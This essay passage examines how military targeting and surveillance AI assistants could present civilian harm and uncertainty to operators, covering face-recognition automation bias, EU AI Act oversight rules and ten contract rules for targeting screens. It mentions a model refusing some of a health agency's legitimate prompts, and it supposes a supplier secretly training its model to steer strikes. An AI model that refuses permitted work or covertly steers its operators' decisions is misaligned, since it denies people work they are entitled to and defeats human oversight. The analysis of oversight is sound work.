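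The objection is therefore sound for some strikes, and the best answer is to show the harm from waiting on the same screen as the harm from striking. For a fixed target, such as the building in Minab, waiting usually does little harm.

The sum counts every life equally, but soldiers and philosophers disagree about how much risk an army should accept for its own troops to spare civilians on the other side. Designers can easily hide this disagreement by leaving one group off the screen, and they can't settle it by choosing a layout.

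### Opponents who exploit restraint

If pictures of civilians make an army hold fire, its enemies have a reason to put civilians near their weapons. Additional Protocol I forbids this, but the attacker's duties under it still apply when the enemy breaks the rule. People a militia has forced to stay in a building are still civilians.

The incentive to hide among civilians comes mostly from the law itself, since any army that takes proportionality seriously gives its opponents some reason to do so. A display adds to that incentive only if it stops strikes that the law would have allowed and the enemy notices. An accurate count of residents should rarely add to it. Emotional material is riskier, because a militia that learned that children deter attacks better than men do would have a reason to keep children in the building.

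Opponents could also fake the evidence, for instance by painting a red cross on the roof of a weapons store. Software that looks for protected symbols would then treat the store as protected. An operator needs to see the source and age of the evidence of civilians, just as with the evidence against the target.

### Prompts that nobody reads

Devitt describes a fatal crash during Uber's testing of a self-driving car in Arizona. Uber had made the car's safety system less sensitive because its warnings distracted the test drivers, who had stopped believing them. The car then struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The software classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, then as "other", and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left. The driver was on her phone and, according to Devitt, she alone took the legal blame.

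If every officer had to tick a box confirming that they had considered civilians, after a few hundred approvals they would probably tick it as automatically as people dismiss cookie notices on websites. The box might even do harm, because the log would then contain hundreds of false statements that someone had thought about civilians.

Designers can reduce the problem by keeping the basic facts in a fixed place and interrupting the operator only when something has changed or doesn't fit, such as a school within 50 metres of a target marked "barracks". Each interruption should require an answer specific to the case. Operators would still come to treat the lack of an interruption as a sign of safety.

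The Uber case also suggests using a second person rather than a prompt. A year before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The second person had looked out for hazards and talked about them with the driver. A colleague whose job is to question the strike is harder to dismiss than a prompt, although Cummings's worry about shared responsibility applies to colleagues too.

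### Making a bad strike look careful

A humane-looking screen could make killing that shouldn't happen look respectable. A strike that kills 15 civilians under a rule that permits 20 looks more careful if the commander has read a page about each household first. Staff who have doubts about a whole campaign might also set them aside because each decision feels thorough.

Vendors already use safeguards to reassure customers. Devitt examined Palantir's 2023 marketing for a military platform built on language models. Palantir promised "industry leading guardrails" and a secure record of what operators and the AI did, which it said would help reduce legal and ethical risks. But she found no clear guidance in the public material on how operators could check the information the language model gave them. Such a record might help an investigator after a wrongful strike, but it could equally help an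 army show that it followed its procedure.

The best reply to this objection is that military lawyers and the laws of war also make war look more respectable, yet few opponents of a war think abolishing them would help its victims. This reply is convincing only as far as a safeguard saves people. No experiment has shown that a display about civilians leads operators to refuse the right strikes, so the objection stands for now. An army that installed such a display and never checked whether it changed any decisions would feel reassured without knowing whether it had protected anyone.

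Even a display that works can't make an unjust war just. Devitt follows the traditional view that states are responsible for going to war and soldiers for how they fight it, so an assistant can help only with the fighting. According to the E-International Relations essay, drones may make wars more likely because they seem to offer a "clean" way to fight, and humane software could strengthen that impression.

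### A test of relevance

One possible rule is that an assistant should show what a conscientious decision-maker would need, as prominently as its relevance deserves, and nothing that designers chose only to produce a feeling. To apply this rule, designers can ask whether learning a fact could change whether, when or how to strike, and whether they would still include it if they knew it would move no operator.

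People disagree widely about what counts as "conscientious." A pacifist would want every screen to present the case against the strike, while some officers would give little weight to anyone on the enemy's side. The laws of war are the obvious common standard, though they are more permissive than many people's ethics. "As prominently as its relevance deserves" is also vague, but designers can at least rank facts by how much they could change the decision. Evidence that a building is a school could stop the strike, so it belongs above a detail that would only change the choice of fuse.

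Some feelings might also help people understand. If a commander can't grasp the difference between five deaths and 15, a picture might be the only way to convey it. A picture would pass the test if it worked, but the experiments with charts that use human figures give little reason to expect that it would.

A target's name passes the test, because it helps the analyst check whether the army has the right man. A bystander's name rarely affects the decision. It matters more in the record afterwards, where it could help survivors such as Barakat, the labourer who lost his arm at Barisha, make a claim.

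It would not be legitimate for a targeting assistant to show its operator a stock photograph of a child, because the child isn't there and the picture would serve only to make the operator feel something. A picture taken an hour ago of two children in the target's courtyard is evidence, and the operator may need to open it to check what the software detected. For most decisions, a line giving the number of children and the time of the sighting would be enough. The law protects a civilian man as much as a child, but the presence of children can still matter in practical ways. For example, small children can't respond to a warning, and they may be at school all morning.

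A target's history of violence is relevant if it shows what he is doing now or is likely to do next. A man who has built bombs for years and bought detonators yesterday is a more important target than a cook. But the law does not allow an army to kill someone as punishment. An attack the target took part in ten years ago shouldn't be at the top of the page, especially if he has since left the group and the page omits that. Photographs of his victims fail the test for the same reason as the stock photograph of the child. Soldiers should find the test easier to accept because it excludes material that provokes anger as well as pity.

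The same fact can pass the test in one situation and fail it in another. If the plan is to bomb a man's house at night, the fact that he has three children is essential. If he is alone in a car on an empty road, it has no bearing on who will be hurt, although many people would still feel that the person about to kill him should know. Some critics will see the test's omission of that feeling as a reason to reject it, since the test lets an army kill a father without telling the operator that he has children.

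### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

Whoever decides what is relevant has considerable power over life and death. In 2026, the American government and the AI company Anthropic fought over a related power, a supplier's right to restrict how the military uses its software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Anthropic's terms for military users of its model Claude prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, because the company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

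Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the limits reflected what the company knew about how its models fail, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Besides its technical argument, the company maintained that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

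Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Another senior official, Emil Michael, wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operations. By his account, Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the conservative lawyer Thayer (2026) puts the general point well: a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of essential technology creates uncertainty in operations.

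The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic could argue that the limits would therefore hardly restrict the Pentagon, while the Pentagon could argue that Anthropic has little to fear from dropping them.

On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court found that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, but that the Pentagon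 was free to choose another supplier.

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

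Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, and Morse expects the full court to take it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

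Neither of Anthropic's limits would have stopped commanders from using Claude to rank targets for a human to approve, so the dispute wasn't about what an assistant should show its operators. But if a supplier secretly trained its model to make strikes harder to approve, its good motives would be no defence under the majority's reasoning. The dissent might not protect the supplier either, because secret steering is deceptive, whereas the judges disagreed about limits that a company states openly.

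### Who should set the standard?

Software makers know best how their models fail, and they should have to disclose it. They can also refuse to sell. But they are poorly placed to decide what officers need to know in a war, and their defaults can work badly in settings they didn't foresee. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a commander in battle might not be able to wait for a fix.

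Operators are the most likely to notice something wrong with a particular case. But if they could choose what their screens showed, those who most wanted to avoid thinking about civilians would see the least about them. Commanders are responsible for the strike and know the operation, but those who want to get through a list quickly also have a reason to keep the page short. Both should be able to add information to the screen but not remove any of the required minimum.

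That leaves the state to set the minimum. It owes the legal duties that the display serves, and in a democracy voters can hold its leaders to account. But governments also want to win, and their standards change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI, according to *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026). A statute would be harder to undo. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly has added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. But a human can have full authority over a strike and still see only a score and a button, so a law about who decides would also need to cover what that person sees.

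The people under the drone have no say in any of this. The E-International Relations essay discusses a method that involves everyone affected by a technology in its design, but concedes that military secrecy limits its use. An army is very unlikely to ask residents of a district it may bomb to comment on its software, but it could consult groups that investigate civilian deaths, which know what past estimates missed. It could also base the minimum on the laws of war, which the residents' own government may have helped to write.

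## Does the answer change when the assistant is used for surveillance?

When an assistant is used for surveillance, there is more reason to show operators how uncertain its outputs are and less reason to show them details about people. An assistant that helps police, border staff or intelligence analysts typically produces a watchlist entry, a face match or a risk flag. Operators can forget the person behind a flag as easily as they can forget the people near a strike. But the more the assistant shows them about someone under surveillance, the more it intrudes on that person's life.

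### Errors that never come back

Most wrong flags do far less harm than a wrong strike, but there are many more of them. Suppose an airport compares the faces of 50,000 passengers a day with a watchlist of 2,000 people. That makes 100 million comparisons, so even software that wrongly matches only one in a million pairs of different people would flag about 100 innocent passengers a day. If few people on the list ever fly, nearly all the alerts will be false because of the same base-rate problem that affected the building detector in an earlier section.

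An analyst who puts a name on a watchlist rarely sees what follows. An army usually inspects the damage after a strike, if only to check that it destroyed the target, but nobody assesses what happened to a traveller whom guards questioned for an hour and released. The errors analysts do learn about are mostly threats they missed. If someone the analyst cleared later carries out an attack, there will be an inquiry, while the innocent traveller may never learn why the guards stopped him. Even an analyst who bears no ill will therefore has a reason to flag doubtful cases.

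Operators also can't learn from mistakes they never hear about. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) points out that experience improves accuracy only if people find out whether they were right.

### Arrests that began with a match

Some wrong matches lead to arrests. In 2024, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He is suing a detective in Florence, Kentucky. According to the complaint, the detective's department treats face recognition only as a source of leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets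 Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

Police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated lists of possible facial recognition matches as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026). *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that one of these arrests cost a man $45,000 and that a court order separated him from his daughter. A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false match, and her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota had no corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

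CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests involving the technology in recent years. The true number is probably higher, because many people, unlike Osorio in this case, can't prove where they were.

No public information suggests that the officers would have acted differently if they had known more about the suspects' lives. Jail staff saw the Tennessee woman in person for six months, so physical distance doesn't explain why it took so long to free her. The investigations seem to have lacked ordinary police work, such as finding out where Osorio was when someone presented the cheque.

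### How a suggested match affects the reviewer

The usual safeguard is a person who compares the two photographs before anyone acts. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers on pairs of strangers whom commercial software would confuse. The volunteers didn't know the software's answer. At a lenient setting, where the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, they accepted 8.5% of its false matches. At the strictest setting, where it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21%. They also recognised only 67% of the genuine matches.

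A strict setting is still much safer. Out of a million pairs of strangers, software that allows one error in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers like these would let roughly 90 of them through. At one error in 100,000, it would produce ten, and they would let about two through. But reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors at the strict setting, because the people whom good software still confuses look alike.

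In practice, reviewers often know the software's answer, and it sways them. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed volunteers pairs of faces, some labelled "same person" and others "different people". When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly judged them to be the same person in 25% of the pairs labelled "same person" and 17% of those labelled "different people". A group that saw no labels made this mistake 19% of the time. The labels had the same effect whether volunteers believed they came from a computer or from another person.

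Accurate advice helps people match faces, though less than it could. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, told 129 people, truthfully, that their software was right 92.3% of the time. The participants were right 65% of the time on their own and 79% after seeing the software's answer, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. That would leave the software's errors uncaught, but the participants were also poor at catching them. When the software was wrong, their accuracy fell by between 31% and 45%, depending on how long they had seen the faces, because many of them abandoned a correct answer.

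Confidence scores have a subtler effect. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 people to compare a suspect's photograph with those of three candidates, all presumably innocent. The candidates were randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the top-scoring candidate's similarity to the suspect at 4.2 on average and the bottom-scoring candidate's at 3.2. Yet the scores didn't affect whom they identified as the criminal, since participants chose each candidate about a third of the time.

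Nearly all these participants were amateurs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. But many police users of face recognition are not experts at comparing faces. Stewart and Kukucka cite a government report which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training. They also cite a study in which irrelevant information swayed experienced crime scene investigators as much as it swayed students.

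### The price of knowing more

In the Airwars story, the army has tracked Christo through the city's hacked cameras and knows what share of his Instagram followers belong to the enemy. A page that presented him as a son and a neighbour would need the same kind of personal information and give the army a reason to gather it on everyone the software scores.

Showing an operator someone's personal details intrudes on that person's privacy. This may be justified when the alternative is a mistaken killing, but it is much harder to defend when a flag leads to a bag search. Suppose software flags a woman because her route is unusual, and the assistant shows the border officer her job, her children and her medical appointments so that he will treat her considerately. Most people would rather have their bag searched than have an officer see all of that.

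Statewatch, a civil liberties group, lists possible uses of AI described in studies for EU institutions, including software to monitor how well individual migrants are integrating. Statewatch knew of no such system in use. If one existed, making it more humane through a fuller picture of each migrant would also make it more invasive.

Information can also remain on file after it has served its purpose. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the Jacksonville father's case, but Payne found that a police report had survived. A sympathetic biography in a police database could survive in the same way, and someone with different aims might read it later.

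Nor do details reliably work in the person's favour. In another part of their experiment, Stewart and Kukucka randomly gave one candidate a record of similar crimes, one a military career, and one a prison term that covered the date of the robbery. The man with the criminal record attracted 51% of the misidentifications. The man who had been in prison at the time couldn't have done it, but he still attracted 26%, slightly more than the veteran. The researchers suspect that some participants noticed the prison and missed the date. (This part of the experiment used Black faces and the part with scores used white ones, so it can't show that stories sway people more than numbers do.)

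Osorio's case shows that sometimes only more information can clear a suspect. But between the match and the arrest, police could have looked for that information by asking one question about one afternoon, without keeping a standing file on his life.

### Showing the stakes without a biography

An assistant can show operators the consequences of a mistake without revealing anything new about the person. Before an officer approves a match, the screen could show that a patrol will arrest this person tonight and how long people usually spend in custody after such an arrest. The officer would then see some of the consequences that are normally hidden from them. No experiment covered here has tested such a message, and officers could leave it unread, like any other routine prompt.

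The age of the data reveals almost nothing about the person, and it is more likely to help because the officer can act on it. If the photograph is 12 years old or nobody has reviewed the watchlist entry since 2019, the officer can ask for a newer picture or a fresh review.

The chance of error is harder to present well. Knowing the software's overall accuracy didn't stop Hua's participants from following its mistakes. A score for each match is more specific, but it can change how similar the faces look to reviewers. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the score until reviewers have recorded their own judgement, then documenting any change of mind. Explanations may not add much. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's help. They agreed with it 59% of the time without explanations about fairness and 57% with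 them, which was not a significant difference.

Another of their suggestions would provide the missing feedback. The system could mix in faces of people who can't be guilty, for example because they died before the crime. A reviewer who picked one would learn of the mistake at once, without anyone collecting more information about the living candidates.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already addresses some of this. It requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much (European Commission, *Article 14*).

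Awareness may not be enough. In Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), labels swayed people's judgements about faces even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. Article 14 also doesn't specifically require the screen to show how a mistake would affect the person identified.

The rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is stricter. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If two verifiers each accepted 21% of false matches, the rate at the strictest setting in Edakoth's experiment, and their errors were independent, both would accept about 4%. The real figure would be higher, because a close lookalike is likely to fool both.

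The checks are even less independent if the second person knows the first one's answer. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), 195 people saw security footage and then a photograph, sometimes with the supposed verdict of someone exceptionally good at recognising faces. When the photograph showed a different person, participants were right 83% of the time after hearing "no match" and 76% after hearing "match". Those who were better at recognising faces were no less susceptible. The word "separately" in Article 14 could mean that the second reviewer must not see the first verdict, but the article isn't explicit. According to a recital in the law's explanatory preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for the same organisation and one may be the system's operator.

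The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the settings where a wrong match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*), so it does not cover military assistants. The preamble justifies the military exclusion partly on the ground that public international law governs defence (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). The Act's application to intelligence work is less clear because, as Verfassungsblog notes, national security is hard to separate from public security. For example, a terrorism watchlist that both spies and police consult could fall inside or outside the Act.

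None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that buys face recognition software in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applies.

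## How could the required behaviour be written down?

Under Article 14, developers must design for a state of mind, since overseers have to "remain aware" of their own tendency to trust the machine. A contract that told a supplier to "promote moral engagement" would have the same fault, because nobody can see an officer's engagement. One supplier might add photographs of children and another a tick box, and both could claim to have complied. Asking officers how engaged they feel helps little, since people in the donation experiments gave different amounts while reporting much the same feelings.

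A testable rule describes what the screen shows in a given situation, so that an inspector with no opinion about the war could check it. For example, a rule could require the screen to show "unknown" if nobody has counted the people in a building. The inspector can test this by entering a building into the system without a count. "Take civilians seriously" is too vague to check this way. An officer may still read "unknown" and feel nothing, but the buyer can at least refuse to pay for a system that shows zero instead.

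### Ten rules for a contract

A buyer could apply the following rules to any page on which someone nominates, reviews or approves a target.

1. Every claim about civilians carries its source and the date and time of the observation behind it. If there is no date, the page shows "date unknown".
2. A number that nobody knows appears as "unknown", never as zero or a blank. A total that includes it begins with "at least".
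3. Expected civilian harm and expected military gain appear on the same page in the same size of type, and neither needs an extra click. The claim of military gain also carries a source and a date.
4. Numbers that software inferred look different from numbers that somebody observed. When sources conflict, the page shows both.
5. A score appears next to a count of how often similar scores turned out to be right, or next to the words "never checked".
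6. The strongest evidence against the nomination appears beside the evidence for it. If nobody has looked for any, the page shows that.
7. Where a strike would kill or wound people, the page uses those words.
8. The software interrupts the officer only for events on a list that headquarters has approved, and each interruption shows what triggered it.
9. Images come only from the evidence behind the nomination or the harm estimate, carry a time and place, and open only when the officer asks for them.
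10. Refusing the strike or asking for another look takes no more clicks than approving it.

The date has to be the date of the observation. Staff reviewed the school building in Minab several times without updating its entry, so a "last reviewed" date could have made the old label look current. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that an AI algorithm reportedly identified the school as a target, whereas officials blamed human analysts, but the age of the data would have mattered in either case.

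A false zero is dangerous partly because software includes it in totals. Suppose a drone counted four people in one house near a target and none in another, and nobody has checked a third. A program that treats a missing number as zero gives a total of four, but we know only that there are at least four people and one unchecked house.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms for rescue workers and soldiers, Longo (2026) asks developers whether operators can tell a measured location from a predicted one, and whether the screen shows when sensors conflict or merges their readings. Merging makes a tidier picture but hides conflicts the operator could check. For example, prototype systems that assess casualties remotely have trouble with motion, blood, dirt and skin tone, and a single confidence score doesn't show which of these caused the uncertainty.

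A ban on euphemism should allow for words that sound evasive but have technical meanings. To "neutralise" a unit can mean to stop it from interfering with an operation without necessarily killing everyone in it, so replacing the word with "kill" everywhere would make some pages false. Codes such as "CDE 5" can stay in a separate panel for the specialists who use them. Longo also advises against metaphors of precision. Calling a strike "surgical" presents a decision to kill as a technical procedure.

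"No imagery for emotional effect" is as hard to test as "promote moral engagement", because an inspector can't see a designer's motives. The rule on images is therefore based on where a picture came from, which an inspector can check. It excludes stock photographs and software-generated pictures, but allows the hour-old picture of two children in a courtyard that passed the relevance test in an earlier section.

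The list of permitted interruptions is probably the hardest part to write. Good candidates include people moving into the area after the harm estimate, a public map that shows a school or clinic at the site, and evidence older than a set limit. If the limit were one day and most files on fixed targets were months old, the software would interrupt officers on nearly every page, and they would soon click through without reading. A limit of five years would interrupt them far less often and would still have flagged the Minab entry, if the software used the date of the observation. Headquarters would have to test several limits on old files before choosing one.

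### One warehouse, two screens

Suppose an army is searching for rockets in a small town, and on 12 May its assistant nominates a warehouse. The table shows a bare version of the page and one that follows the rules.

| Bare page | Compliant page | What the change is for |
|---|---|---|
| Target 4471 | Warehouse, Mill Road. Suspected rocket store. | Names the building and marks the claim as a suspicion |
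| Score: 87 | Score 87. Of 60 buildings with similar scores that analysts checked, 41 were military. | Keeps the officer from reading 87 as an 87% chance |
| (nothing) | For: drone video, 10 May, shows men carrying in six long crates. One informant, 3 May, reported rockets. | Lets the officer judge the evidence and its age |
| (nothing) | Against: the shop next door sells irrigation pipe in similar crates. | Gives a reason for doubt that someone can check |
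| Civilians: 0 | People inside: unknown. Nobody has watched the doors. | Separates an empty building from an unexamined one |
| CDE: low | House to the east: 7 people, drone video, 11 May, 14:10. House to the west: 5 people assumed from a standard table. Estimate: 4 deaths in the houses, plus any inside the warehouse. | Replaces a label with deaths, and separates a count from an assumption |
| Value: high | Expected gain: destroys up to 40 rockets, if they are there. Analyst's estimate from the video, 10 May. | Holds the military claim to the same standard as the civilian one |
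| (nothing) | Last rocket from this district: 6 May. A drone can watch the doors from 21:00 tonight. | Shows the risk of waiting and what waiting could achieve |
| Confirm / Reject | Approve strike / Ask for another look / Refuse | Adds a third choice, and drops a word that implies the machine has already decided |

The bare page makes the strike look almost routine. On the compliant page, the chance that the building is military is about 68%, judging by past scores, and nobody knows who is inside. A careful commander would send the drone first. The compliant page contains no portrait and nothing about anyone's family, and every line could affect the decision.

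The compliant page does take longer to read. It has about 130 words, so reading it takes roughly half a minute at a normal speed of 240 words a minute. That is more than the 20 seconds an Israeli officer reported spending on each target. One person would need about nine hours to read a thousand such pages, without stopping to think about any of them. If a buyer asks for this display but keeps the old quota, officers will skip most of it.

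The supplier can't comply alone either. Software can print "11 May, 14:10" only if the army's database stores the time, and somebody has to check old nominations before the page can show that 41 of 60 were military. The contract should oblige the army to supply these records. Until it does, an accurate page would quite often have to show "date unknown" and "never checked".

### When the assistant answers in prose

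A fixed page has a place for each fact, so a missing fact leaves a visible gap, but a language model that answers questions in prose can omit a fact without leaving one. If an officer asks which of five warehouses probably holds the most rockets, "Mill Road" could be a correct answer, and the officer might never learn that nobody has watched that warehouse's doors.

The contract therefore has to list what the assistant must volunteer. Whenever an answer ranks a target, recommends it or helps to plan a strike on it, the assistant should add what the records show about civilians there, how old those records are, and the strongest evidence against the nomination. If nobody has looked for civilians, it should say so. One sentence on each would be enough. In later answers about the same target, the assistant should give these facts again only when they have changed or when the officer is about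 to approve the strike, because officers would learn to skip them if they came at the end of every reply.

The assistant may write "no civilians" only if somebody looked for civilians and found none, and it should give the time of the search. When it summarises a report, it must keep any doubts expressed in the original, so it can't shorten "possible weapons store" to "weapons store". Each factual claim should link to a record that the officer can open. If there is no record, the assistant should say so instead of offering a plausible guess.

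Language models also tend to agree with the view a question implies. An officer who types "confirm the building is clear" should get the same facts as one who asks whether anybody could be inside. An inspector can check this by asking about the same building in many ways.

The assistant should not plead with the officer, try to reassure them, describe an imagined family or express sorrow about the strike. Once it has supplied the required facts and the officer has decided to go ahead, it should raise the matter again only if it has something new to report.

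No list of rules can cover every sentence a model might write. A safer design would have ordinary software fetch the required facts from the database and display them in a fixed panel beside every answer about a target. The model would write only the rest. Its prose could still mislead an officer who ignored the panel, but the facts would stay on the screen however the answer was worded.

### How designers could find the missing rules

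Someone who writes such a list alone will miss things. Value-sensitive design is a method for finding them. Designers identify the people whom a technology affects, ask what those people value, turn the answers into technical requirements, and repeat the process as the design changes. Longo reports the criticism that this method treats values as fixed even though technology can change them. For example, officers who have used a casualty limit for years may come to value staying under it.

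*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes the military version, in which soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians work together through a scenario where things go wrong and mark each point where two values conflict. If one of those things had been the opening of a school in a former military building, the group might well have asked for the date of every observation.

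Their goal is "meaningful human control", which they define as people, not machines, making all the moral decisions, with enough time and information to do so. Taken strictly, this definition rules out "any autonomous machine behavior that influences the decision's outcome", which includes ranking targets. Yet they also say that people and machines can estimate collateral damage together. The definition alone therefore gives a developer little guidance on what a targeting assistant may do.

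Their "team design patterns", which are reusable descriptions of who does what and when, are more useful. In one pattern, people make the moral decisions before the operation and the machine applies them. In another, the machine only detects morally sensitive situations and hands them to a person. The rule on interruptions combines the two, because headquarters decides in advance which situations deserve a second look and the software hands them to a person when they arise. People who decide in advance have more time to think but know less about the case, so an officer still has to make the final decision about each strike.

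The team also had eight soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual town, where they worked with a dog-shaped robot after an explosion in a block of flats. The soldiers felt less in control when they couldn't tell what the robot was doing out of sight. Some of them thought human control was important but didn't want to have to approve many of the robot's actions, so the researchers added a requirement to limit communication between soldier and robot. A study of eight people and an unarmed robot can't settle how a targeting screen should work, but this complaint is a good reason to keep the list of interruptions short.

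In another design for warfare technology, the operator and the machine each record their own interpretation of the same data, so that differences become visible. Eight navy officers tried a system built on this idea and liked how it divided the work. Some said they didn't fully agree with the machine's interpretation but accepted it. The officers' approval doesn't show whether accepting it was sensible teamwork or the beginning of automation bias.

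Ethical theories give only limited direction. Design researchers have sketched four screens for the operator of an unarmed surveillance drone, each based on a different theory. The utilitarian screen has a green bar for expected benefits to local civilians and a red one for risks to the operator's own troops. The duty-based screen lists duties that may apply, such as protecting civilians under the Geneva Conventions. The screen based on the ethics of relationships shows a hospital manager's name and photograph, along with the fact that the hospital also distributes food and water. The virtue ethics screen reminds the operator of relevant virtues and of an officer who once showed them.

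These sketches are thought experiments, and not all of their content would meet the ten rules. The line about food and water would stay, because it points to deaths that the standard casualty estimate leaves out. The rules would exclude the manager's photograph, which is not evidence of anything, and the coloured bars would need numbers and sources. An officer who sees a reminder of virtues such as courage before every decision will probably stop noticing it within days.

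Longo warns that fixing the screen alone won't be enough. If the log records only that an officer approved something, the blame for a mistake will fall on that officer, however uncertain the information was. This suggests adding to the list that the system must save each page exactly as the officer saw it. Longo reviewed literature but tested no screens, and presents the design advice as working hypotheses. Much of the advice consists of questions for developers. Longo says "not decided yet" is often the most useful answer, because it identifies a choice that they can still make well.

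### What official policies already require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These requirements concern the machine, not the people near the target, so the bare page about the warehouse could meet all of them. The directive also may not cover software that only recommends targets to a person, because it governs weapons.

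That could change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, the interface conditions would plausibly cover targeting assistants too.

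The update could also weaken the directive. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what would limit the risks if the revision sped up the fielding of weapons, shortened their testing or reduced human judgement. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

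A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places responsibility for the lawful use of AI tools on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is a good argument for display rules, though the Pentagon didn't offer it as one. If officers are responsible for lawful use, the department should buy them tools that display the information they need to meet that responsibility.

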